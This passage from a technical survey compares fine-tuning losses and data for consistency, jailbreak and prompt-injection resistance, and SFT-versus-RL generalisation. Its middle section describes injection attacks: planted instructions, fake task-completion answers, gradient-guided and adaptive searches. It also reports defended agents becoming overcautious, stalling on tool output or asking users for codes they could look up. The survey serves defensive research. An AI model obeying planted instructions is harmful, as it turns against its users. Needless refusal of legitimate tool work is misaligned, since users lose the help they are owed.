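| GRPO with the consistency reward | 69.3% | 64.4% | 80.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 73.8% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

Vanilla SFT did slightly better than GRPO on ConVBench, which has the same kind of question pairs as the training set, so the ordinary loss was enough to make the model consistent on familiar kinds of questions. On V*Bench, a 191-question visual search test, SFT lowered accuracy by 7 points, while GRPO raised it by 16.

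This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency reward, because GRPO also trains on the model's own samples and its objective differs in other ways. The study doesn't include a run with only the accuracy reward. When Jing and colleagues lowered the weight of the consistency reward from 0.5 to 0.3, the model got both questions right on 60.3% of pairs instead of 64.4%, and its accuracy on V*Bench fell by 4 points. These drops suggest the reward helps, but they don't measure its full effect.

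They also trained a version without the accuracy reward, and it still got both questions right on 61.7% of pairs. They take this as evidence that agreement alone can teach the model. But their program counts two answers as agreeing if both match GPT-4.1's answers or neither does, so this version also depended on those answers.

Changing the training data mattered most on ConVBench. A model trained with GRPO on 5,000 examples from a different visual-reasoning dataset answered both questions correctly on only 41.7% of pairs. It scored 75.4% on V*Bench, still 11 points above the model before fine-tuning, so most of the gain on V*Bench didn't require the paired questions.

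Data volume had a more limited effect. Jing and colleagues varied the training set from 1,000 to 5,000 images and found that most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 and that growth slowed after 3,000. They don't say whether vanilla SFT follows the same curve, so it is unclear whether more images would have reduced or worsened its loss on V*Bench.

### Majority answers across prompt formats

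When several prompts mean the same thing, none of them is obviously the clean one. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, let the model vote instead. They put each test question into between 4 and 15 formats and recorded the answer to each. If one answer c* had more than half of the V votes, they trained the model to give it in every format:

$$L_{\text{CCE}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log p_\theta\big(c^*\mid x^{(v)}\big)$$

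Here x^(v) is the question in format v. This loss is ordinary cross-entropy, with the majority answer in place of a human label. The full method adds divergence terms. When the model's prediction for a format is uncertain or differs from the majority answer, these terms pull it towards the most confident predictions in the majority.

Agreement here is the probability that two randomly chosen formats give the same answer. If seven of ten formats give one answer and three give another, 48 of the 90 ordered pairs match, so agreement is 53%. The table shows average changes for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 datasets. F1 measures correctness by combining precision and recall.

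| Training | Change in agreement | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise divergence only (swarm distillation) | −0.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Cross-entropy on majority answers | +11.7 points | +8.4 points |
| Cross-entropy and divergence terms | +11.6 points | +8.9 points |

Almost all of the gain came from cross-entropy on the majority answers. The divergence terms added about half a point of F1 and did not improve agreement, and the earlier method that used only a divergence did badly. This matches Li and colleagues' result for OpenVLA, where every wording also had the same target.

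The benefit extended to formats the model had not seen in training. It also transferred between datasets, with a higher F1 in 74 of 80 combinations of training and test data. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the correct labels, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by training on majority answers instead.

Majority voting can also entrench a model's errors. On the three datasets where the model's majority answers were least reliable, the full method raised agreement by 0.9 to 3.5 points but did not noticeably improve F1. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. On ANLI R1, a test of logical inference, F1 rose from 39.2 to 58.4. Hejabi and colleagues report F1 as well as agreement because agreement alone would not show this difference.

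### Paraphrases chosen to cause errors

Fixed formats may miss the wordings that cause the most errors. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to write difficult paraphrases of factual questions. A paraphrase earns a reward only if a second model judges that its meaning is unchanged. It earns more if it differs from the other candidates and if a question-answering model gets it wrong after getting the original right.

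The paraphrases cause errors even in models that were not involved in the training. Yu and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly and counted how many it got wrong when they were paraphrased.

| Model, on SimpleQuestions | Originally correct | Wrong on one paraphrase | Wrong on at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.1% | 34.6% | 71.2% |
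| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% |

Counting only the questions a model first answered correctly makes the models look somewhat less stable than they are. A weak model sometimes gets an answer right by luck, and rewording these questions can only turn correct answers into wrong ones. Some paraphrases may also change the question in ways that the judging model missed.

Yu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on these paraphrases improved accuracy on reworded questions. Like adversarial training, the approach looks for inputs that the model gets wrong, but a developer can train on the finished paraphrases with the ordinary loss. The gain can be attributed to the paraphrases' difficulty only if it exceeds the gain from training on the same number of ordinary paraphrases. Hejabi and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary variation in wording can already help a good deal when the training targets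 are right.

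## Fine-tuning objectives and resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

Some people write prompts specifically to make a language model misbehave. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, while in a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads on the user's behalf. Developers can train a model to resist such attacks, but they can also accidentally weaken its resistance when they fine-tune it on harmless data for another purpose. A loss that limits this weakening won't necessarily make the model more resistant than it was before fine-tuning.

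### Losing resistance through harmless fine-tuning

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied the accidental effect. They fine-tuned five instruction-following models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B). The training data covered school maths problems (GSM8K), engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. All runs used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, with the same learning rate and batch size. Each run stopped after a fixed budget of between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens.

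Of the six objectives, vanilla SFT, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting all use the vanilla loss, the last two with altered prompts. The fourth adds a KL penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the fifth is DPO. The sixth, ORPO, combines the vanilla loss with a preference term:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma\big(\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

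Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the objective made little difference to attack success rate, which depended mainly on the starting model. Differences between objectives became clear at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. For Llama 3.1 trained on maths, attack success rose fastest under vanilla SFT and DPO, and ORPO ended up with the lowest rate. More vanilla SFT on correct, harmless maths solutions therefore made the model easier to jailbreak. A larger token budget also means more updates, so we can't tell whether the extra examples or the extra updates caused the increase.

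At 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model was slightly more resistant to attacks than the model trained with inoculation prompting, but much less accurate at maths. Its attack success rate was 8.7%, compared with 9.3%, and it solved 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5%. ORPO also produced less accurate models than the other objectives at small token budgets.

The averages over all budgets support a weaker conclusion than the growth curves do. These averages are attack success rates for Llama 3.1, with 95% margins of error.

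| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla SFT | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 12.3% ± 1.9 | 12.4% ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% ± 1.4 | 12.4% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 11.2% ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 | 10.9% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.6% ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% ± 1.4 | 10.8% ± 1.7 | 12.3% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 | 11.5% ± 1.7 | 11.9% ± 1.8 | 11.5% ± 1.7 |
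| KL penalty | 11.5% ± 1.6 | 11.0% ± 1.7 | 12.0% ± 1.8 | 11.7% ± 1.7 |

On maths, vanilla SFT has the second-lowest average and the KL penalty has the highest, although Vennemeyer and colleagues describe SFT as consistently more vulnerable and the penalty as protective. Averaging combines small budgets, where the objectives differ little, with large ones, so it could hide a rise under SFT at large budgets, but it doesn't easily explain why the KL penalty does worst. On the other three tasks, the differences are smaller than the margins of error. ORPO's advantage on maths is the best-supported result, though even there its interval overlaps with vanilla SFT's.

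The objectives also differed in persona drift, a change in the character a model expresses when nobody is attacking it. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how often the models' answers to personality questions matched Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic traits. Such answers became more common at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens under vanilla SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no statistically significant drift at any budget. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable, so the drift wasn't part of a general decline. Inoculation prompting did no better than vanilla SFT on this measure, perhaps because the personality questions don't resemble the requests for bad behaviour in its training prompts.

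All six objectives share the same task data, but DPO and ORPO also train on rejected, unsafe responses. That extra data can't fully explain ORPO's lower attack rate, because DPO had it too and became more vulnerable at about the same pace as SFT. ORPO may have done better because it combines the extra data with the vanilla loss. Alternatively, the DPO run may have lacked its usual protection against drift, since the study's DPO formula leaves out the comparison with the original model. A useful further control would be to add refusals of harmful requests to the maths data and train on the mixture with vanilla SFT.

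### Model size and adversarial training

Even if ordinary fine-tuning can erode resistance, a larger model might start with more of it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025, first version July 2024) on two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most of the experiments used classifiers they had fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. The attacks added a short string of tokens, chosen at random or by a search, to an input. Attack success rate again counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack.

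Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no visible difference on a task that compared word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted jailbreaks better, but those models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from each example of it.

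Adversarial training was much more dependable. In each round, the team searched for strings that fooled the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. This applies the min-max formula to tokens instead of colour values. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation.

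Training on random strings was a poor substitute for training on the gradient-guided attack. It reduced that attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained less. Training on the gradient-guided attack also protected models against a weaker search method, but the protection transferred less well to other positions in the prompt. When the attack string came nine-tenths of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted.

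Howe and colleagues also compared what attackers and defenders have to spend. For Pythia on spam detection, they estimated the computation A that an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the points lie near a straight line with a slope s below 1, which corresponds to:

$$A = k\,D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 41% more resources each time the defender doubled D. At every model size in the study, an attacker could therefore keep up by increasing resources more slowly than the defender. But the constant k rises with model size. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more resources than defending it. This is an extrapolation from one family of classifiers, and it assumes that the attacker uses the kind of attack the defender trained on.

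### What a rejected response adds

Prompt injection allows a closer comparison of losses, because two well-known defences build their training data in almost the same way. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses the vanilla loss. It takes a public set of instructions, each with its data and a good response, and leaves half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, it inserts an instruction from another example into the data part, if there is one. Half of these insertions follow a fake answer meant to suggest that the original task is finished. The target is always the response to the original instruction. StruQ also marks the boundary between instruction and data with reserved tokens, and filters them out of the data so that an attacker can't imitate them.

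The StruQ models resisted nearly all handwritten attacks but often failed when an attacker used the model's gradients to search for a harmful string. For Llama-7B, the success rate of that search fell only from 97% to 58%. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute this weakness to the loss. Their method, SecAlign, adds the response to the planted instruction as a rejected response and trains with DPO:

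$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid\tilde{x})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid\tilde{x})} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid\tilde{x})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid\tilde{x})}\right)$$

Here x̃ is the prompt with the planted instruction, y_w the desired response, y_l the rejected one and p_ref the model before this training. SecAlign sets β to 0.1. Each logarithm measures how much training has changed the log-probability of one response. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the desired response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If training raises the log-probability of the desired response by 2 nats and lowers that of the rejected response by 30, the margin is 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 and the loss is 0.04. With vanilla SFT, only the 2-nat increase would lower the loss.

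In a classifier with two classes, raising the probability of one answer lowers the other. A language model can give an enormous number of responses, so the probability it adds to the desired response may come from harmless alternatives instead of the dangerous one. In training runs on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the rejected response fell to about −140 with StruQ and about −300 with SecAlign. At either level, that exact response is practically impossible after a simple injection. SecAlign's lower value probably matters when an attacker searches for text that raises the probability again.

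The table shows the success rate of the best search-based attack, followed by the share of ordinary responses that a judging model preferred to those of an older reference model.

| Model | Undefended | StruQ (vanilla loss) | SecAlign (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% / 67.0% | 27% / 70.7% | 1% / 69.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% / 85.4% | 45% / 80.8% | 8% / 85.9% |
| Llama-7B | 97% / 55.5% | 60% / 54.6% | 14% / 56.1% |
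| Mistral-7B | 95% / 72.2% | 41% / 72.2% | 1% / 72.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% / 69.5% | 43% / 68.8% | 9% / 68.9% |

SecAlign did far better on every model without lowering the quality of ordinary responses much. The comparison doesn't isolate the loss, though. Both methods use the same collection of instructions, but several other things differ:

- Every SecAlign preference example contains a planted instruction, and 90% of these are plain insertions without a fake answer.
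- When SecAlign starts from a base model, it first gives it ordinary instruction tuning and then applies DPO. StruQ has a single stage.
- SecAlign updates less than 0.5% of the parameters, and StruQ updates all of them.

The number of examples doesn't explain the gap between SecAlign and StruQ. The SecAlign paper compares the two methods on equal samples of the data. More examples made both more secure, but SecAlign's attack success rate was about half of StruQ's at each size. SecAlign's rate with a fifth of the data was still lower than StruQ's with all of it. The missing control is vanilla SFT on SecAlign's prompts and desired responses, starting from the same model and updating the same parameters.

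A comparison of preference losses on Llama-7B gives some indirect evidence that a stronger push away from the bad response helps. With the same training data, the gradient-guided attack succeeded 15% of the time after DPO and 34% after ORPO, in which the vanilla loss dominates. A third method, KTO, lowered the rate to 9% but took five times as much computation as DPO. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the opposite order for DPO and ORPO, with ORPO more robust. Their models were drifting during long training on unrelated tasks, so the term that limited drift may have mattered more.

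*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that these attack rates rest mainly on a single planted instruction, which asks the model to print a particular phrase. On a benchmark with 9,100 different planted tasks, the SecAlign team found that attacks succeeded 0.1% to 2.1% of the time against StruQ and 3.6% to 11.0% of the time against SecAlign, depending on the position of the injection. But StruQ's ordinary responses were much worse, and a model that responds badly to everything will also follow fewer planted instructions. A judging model preferred StruQ's responses to the undefended model's only 18.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for SecAlign's, where 50% would mean equal quality.

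### Better attacks and a better reference model

Despite SecAlign's low rates, its successor, Meta-SecAlign, fails more than 95% of the time against recent adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising the injection to suit the model. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attributes these failures to both the training data and the loss, and reports the effect of changing each.

Their change to the data is adversarial training. A language model acting as the attacker writes and revises injections against the current model, and training uses the strongest of 240 attempts. Their change to the loss concerns p_ref. DPO measures progress from the original model's behaviour on the injected prompt, which is exactly the behaviour that the developer wants to remove. SecPO measures it from the original model's behaviour on the clean prompt x:

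$$L_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid\tilde{x})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid\tilde{x})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose the original model favours the desired response by 50 nats on the clean prompt, but favours the bad response by 10 nats once the injection is added. After training shifts this preference by 40 nats, the model favours the desired response by 30 despite the injection. With β at 0.1, the DPO margin is 0.1 × 40 = 4, and the example has only 2% of its maximum influence on further training. The SecPO margin is 0.1 × (30 − 50) = −2, and the example still has 88% of its maximum influence. Both losses push the model in the same direction on any single example, but SecPO pushes harder on the examples where the injection changed the original model's preference most, so changing the objective works like reweighting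 the data.

Across three adaptive attacks, adversarial training reduced success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign. Using the SecPO loss instead of DPO reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with both changes, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Performance on nine benchmarks of ordinary ability did not noticeably drop. These measurements are newer than those of Howe and colleagues, and they come from a model that writes text and uses tools rather than from a classifier. The group that designed the new defence also ran the tests, and earlier results from SecAlign are a reason to wait for others to attack the new defence.

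Chen, Peng and colleagues released their training set of strong injections and report that training on it, without generating new attacks, reduced attack success rates by at least a factor of 2.5. So a fixed dataset can provide at least part of the benefit of adversarial training.

### Side effects on harmless tasks

Training against injections can damage ordinary behaviour. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on 5,000 tool-use sessions containing injections, separately with vanilla SFT, DPO and self-distillation. Every run took 313 steps and updated the same number of parameters. They then measured how far each model's predictions had moved from the original model's on 500 harmless questions. The KL divergence was about 0.044 nats per token after vanilla SFT, 0.029 after DPO and 0.001 after self-distillation.

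Self-distillation trains the model to reproduce the original model's predictions from the clean session, whether or not the new model sees an injection:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h'_i)\big)$$

Here q_i is the original model's prediction for the i-th token in the clean session, and h'_i is the preceding text, either clean or with the injection added. This loss is close to the divergence that BCT minimises, but it uses the probabilities of many possible next tokens instead of one sampled response. Part of its advantage may come from the clean sessions in training, which directly train the model to stay the same. The target responses also differ between the three runs, so the loss may not explain all of the difference in drift.

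Dhouib and colleagues also tested complete tasks, because small drift on harmless questions doesn't prove that a model is still useful. Some defended models stopped halfway because they had become reluctant to act on anything a tool returned. One that was supposed to change a password asked the user for a verification code it could have looked up. The full method also trains on tasks where the model must follow legitimate guidance from a tool. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1 point. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, was equally robust but lost 7 points on harmless tasks. The attacks in this test were fixed in advance, so the 1.0% isn't comparable with SecPO's 8.8% against an adaptive attacker.

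### Changed data with the ordinary loss

Changing the data was nearly enough to stop simple attacks. The undefended versions of the base models in the SecAlign study are a good control because they received vanilla SFT on the same instructions without the injections. The table gives the success rate of the best handwritten attack.

| Base model | Vanilla SFT, clean data | Vanilla SFT, injected data (StruQ) | SecAlign |
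|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 75% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Including the rejected response in training could improve results here by at most 4 more points. It gave a large advantage only when the attacker searched for an effective attack. BCT's gains against jailbreaks also came from changing the data and training with ordinary cross-entropy.

Data can also cover a situation that safety training has left out. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. A model learns to open with a refusal, but if an attack gets it past the opening, it tends to continue with the harmful answer. Ordinary safety data contain no examples of recovering from such a start. Qi and colleagues therefore built some, each with a harmful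 request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. If y_{≤k} is that beginning and r is the refusal, the loss on such an example is:

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta\big(r\mid x,\,y_{\le k}\big)$$

The training used the standard loss, computed only on the refusal so that the model wouldn't learn to write the harmful part of the response. The training data also included ordinary examples to preserve the model's usefulness. After this training, the Llama 2 chat model resisted several kinds of jailbreak better than before. It had already seen refusals in earlier safety training, so the new element was where in the response the refusal began.

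*Know Thy Enemy* (2026) applies the vanilla loss to prompt injection in another way, by training on responses that begin with a written analysis of the instructions in the input and then give the answer. It does this for both clean and injected examples, so the model practises identifying which instructions to follow before acting on any of them.

It is still unclear how well data alone can protect a model against an attacker who searches for injections that work. StruQ's training data contained only simple injections, so its failures against searched ones may be due to its narrow data as much as to the vanilla loss. Training with vanilla SFT on the strong injections from the SecPO study would help separate the two explanations.

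## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better because of its objective or its data

In the debate over vanilla supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), robustness means transfer to new rules, images or tasks, not resistance to attacks. For example, a model trained on maths problems might have to answer science questions. Several studies have found that RL transfers better than SFT. But RL changes both the training responses and the objective, so it is hard to tell which change helps.

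### Who writes the responses

In SFT, a person, a program or another model writes the target responses before training starts. In RL with checkable rewards, the model in training writes several responses to each prompt, and a program scores each one, typically with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the version that several of these studies use, compares the scores within each group of G responses. Leaving out details that limit the size of each update, its loss for one prompt is:

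$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here r_i is the reward for response y_i, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, r̄ is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each correct response then has a weight of 1.73, so training makes it more likely, and each wrong one has −0.58, so training makes it less likely. Vanilla SFT gives every target the same positive weight.

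| | Vanilla SFT | RL with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the responses | A person, a program or another model | The model in training |
| Responses per prompt | Usually one | Several, often eight |
| Wrong responses | Usually removed beforehand | Made less likely |

The first two rows describe data, and SFT could copy both. In fact, SFT on the model's own correct responses, sampled afresh at every step, is already a simple form of RL. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no comparison within the group, the gradient of the expected reward is:

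$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = P(\text{correct})\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ correct}\big]$$

This update is the SFT update on the model's correct answers, multiplied by how often the model answers correctly. As with adversarial training, nobody can prepare the training data in advance.

### New rules and new images

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, made the best-known case for the objective, using two tasks whose rules change between training and testing. In a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learns to answer with compass directions such as "north", but the test requires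 relative directions such as "left". Each task has a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B enough SFT to follow the required format. They then trained it further with either more SFT or PPO, an RL algorithm older than GRPO, using equal computation for each. They also tested visual changes by training on black cards and testing on red ones, and by training on routes in New York and testing on routes in nine cities around the world. The table gives the success rate, except in the two navigation tests with a new rule, where it gives the share of correct steps.

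| Test | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game with images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new rule | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new rule | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game with images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

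RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one. Under new rules, most of the gap between them comes from SFT's losses. In the text version of navigation, for example, SFT lost 79.5 points and RL gained 11.0. In the visual tests, most of the gap comes from RL's gains. The percentages in the last row are based on only 18 routes. RL raised the number of successes from 3 to 14, and SFT lowered it from 3 to 2.

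In SFT, every target used a compass direction, so the loss gave the model no reason to check which words the prompt allowed. But the RL run also used only one rule, so a lack of varied rules can't explain the difference by itself. Other aspects of the training, such as the number of tokens, might help explain it. Chu and colleagues estimate that RL uses about three times as much computation per training token as SFT, because of sampling. With equal computation, the SFT run trained on about three times as many tokens, which gave it more opportunity to drift from the starting point.

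RL training also included feedback. After a wrong answer, the model received a description of its error and could try again, and the tests allowed retries too. The main SFT examples contained only an expert's correct answer to the original prompt. In the text card game, RL raised success under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts but only 0.48 points with one, so much of its gain there depended on the retries.

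Chu and colleagues tested whether SFT failed because its examples lacked mistakes and feedback by training on transcripts that included both. Success under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself rather than its data. The control rules out the simplest explanation based on the format of the examples, but it doesn't test SFT on a wider range of rules, so the evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion.

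RL failed on the text card game without SFT first, because the model wrote long, unstructured responses that the program couldn't score. It also couldn't fix a navigation model that had overfitted so badly during SFT that it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule. In these experiments, RL seems to have strengthened abilities that the model already had.

### More supervised examples and lower scores

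SFT can do more damage as the training set grows. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, trained vision-language models on step-by-step reasoning and tested them on six benchmarks of visual maths and logic. The average score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B was 31.8% before training, 21.6% after SFT on 25,000 examples and 12.7% after SFT on 126,000. GRPO on about 25,000 other questions raised the score to 35.4%. *Be Consistent!* found a similar contrast on a visual search test.

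These comparisons change the data along with the objective:

- About 60% of the RL questions came from maths datasets, compared with about 20% of the SFT examples. The benchmarks mostly test maths.
- DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, wrote most of the SFT reasoning from captions.
- The smaller SFT set contained the answers that two small Qwen models found least predictable. It therefore favoured text unlike anything the model would write itself.
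- Chen, Tu and colleagues deliberately put harder questions in the RL set.

The two sets differ in predictability as well as size, because the 101,000 examples added to the smaller set to make 126,000 are the more predictable ones. A model might find these easier to imitate, yet the score fell further with the larger set. Training on the larger set probably also took more updates, which would move the model further from its starting point.

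SFT before RL also hurt performance. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-7B scored 32.5% after GRPO alone and 19.8% after SFT followed by GRPO. The base version scored 30.7% and 25.7%, respectively. This is consistent with Chu and colleagues' finding that RL needed SFT first, because their model couldn't produce usable answers without SFT.

The gains from RL were much smaller than the losses from SFT. GRPO raised the scores of the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL by 3.6 and 2.4 points, respectively, and slightly lowered the score of Qwen2-VL-2B. These results are good evidence against training a model to imitate another model's reasoning, but weaker evidence that the RL objective teaches general reasoning.

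### Robot policies and recovery from mistakes

In robotics, RL's advantage depends on what changes at test time. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained OpenVLA in simulation to pick up an object and put it in a container, varying the table, the object and the starting positions. The SFT policy's performance levelled off at around 16,000 demonstrated trajectories. They trained the RL policy with PPO after a short warm-up on 140 demonstrations, then tested both policies on conditions absent from training.

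| Type of change | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | New starting positions, or an object that moves during the attempt | RL far ahead |
| Semantics | New objects, containers and phrasings | RL moderately ahead |
| Vision | New tables, textures and image noise | About equal |

Liu, Gao and colleagues point to compounding errors as a weakness of SFT. A policy that makes a small mistake can end up in a position that no expert demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another. Suppose a policy makes one mistake per 1,000 steps while it stays on the expert's path, and a task takes 100 steps. The policy averages 0.1 wrong steps per task if it recovers immediately from each mistake, but about 5 if every step after the first mistake is also wrong.

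An RL policy makes mistakes during training and gets a reward when it recovers from them, so its training data includes situations that 16,000 successful demonstrations might not. This would also explain why RL did no better on new tables and textures, since exploration moves the robot's arm into new positions but doesn't change the tables or textures it sees.

The RL algorithm PPO, which collects new attempts throughout training, did better than DPO, which learned preferences from a fixed set of trajectories. Liu, Gao and colleagues suspect that DPO suffered from sparse rewards and from the difference between its fixed data and the situations the policy later encountered. Fine-tuning OpenVLA with the ordinary loss on successful trajectories from the PPO policy would test how much of PPO's advantage comes from the data alone.

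### Changing the supervised data

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) tested SFT on Chu and colleagues' card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. SFT had failed under new instructions largely because its training prompts all used the same template. With more varied prompts, SFT transferred to instructions it hadn't seen. Adding written reasoning to the targets helped with harder versions of the tasks, and SFT with both changes matched or beat RL.

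This result fits the earlier account of shortcuts. If face cards always count as 10, the sentence stating that rule adds no information about the answer, and the model can ignore it. Once the rule varies, the vanilla loss rewards the model for reading it. Chu and colleagues' extra transcripts added mistakes and feedback, which don't create that incentive to read the rule.

The training data also differ in difficulty. GRPO gives no weight to a prompt where all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean. The absolute values of the eight weights add up to 5.3 when one response is right, 6.9 when two are and 8.0 when four are. GRPO therefore learns most from problems of medium difficulty, whereas SFT gives full weight to problems the model could never have solved.

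In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), Lu and colleagues applied a similar filter to SFT for vision-language models. They removed the hard examples from the training set and kept the ordinary loss, and the resulting models transferred better than models trained with RL.

### Four ways to match reinforcement learning's data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, made the most thorough attempt to give SFT the same data as RL. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 maths problems, sampling eight rollouts for each. This raised its average score on five maths benchmarks from 42.7 to 50.9. Its average also rose from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve benchmarks that measure transfer to other areas, including science, planning and common sense.

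They then built SFT sets from the same problems, with a different way of matching the RL run each time.

| What the SFT set matches | Contents | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One correct response per problem, found in up to 128 attempts | About 15,000 |
| Solvable prompts | One correct response for each problem that the RL run solved at least once | About 10,000 |
| Correct rollouts | As many correct responses per problem as the RL run produced | About 39,000 |
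| All rollouts | The same 39,000, plus about 98,000 wrong responses | About 138,000 |

They made two versions of each set, one with responses from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and one with responses from the Qwen2.5-7B model already trained with RL. All the SFT runs used the vanilla loss.

The set of 10,000 led to better transfer than the set of 15,000. The smaller set leaves out the problems that the RL run never solved, so this result agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding about hard examples. Matching the number of correct rollouts brought the transfer score close to RL's, and matching all rollouts closed the remaining gap. The table gives average transfer scores for the smaller prompt-matched sets and the largest sets. RL scored 43.8.

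| Source of the responses | About 15,000 | About 138,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The larger set adds 5.0 points when the responses come from the RL-trained model, but only 1.8 when they come from Qwen3-14B. This widens the gap between the two sources from 3.8 points to 7.0. Matching the number of rollouts was not enough by itself, since SFT on 138,000 responses from Qwen3-14B still scored 7.1 points below RL and only 2.9 above the untrained model.

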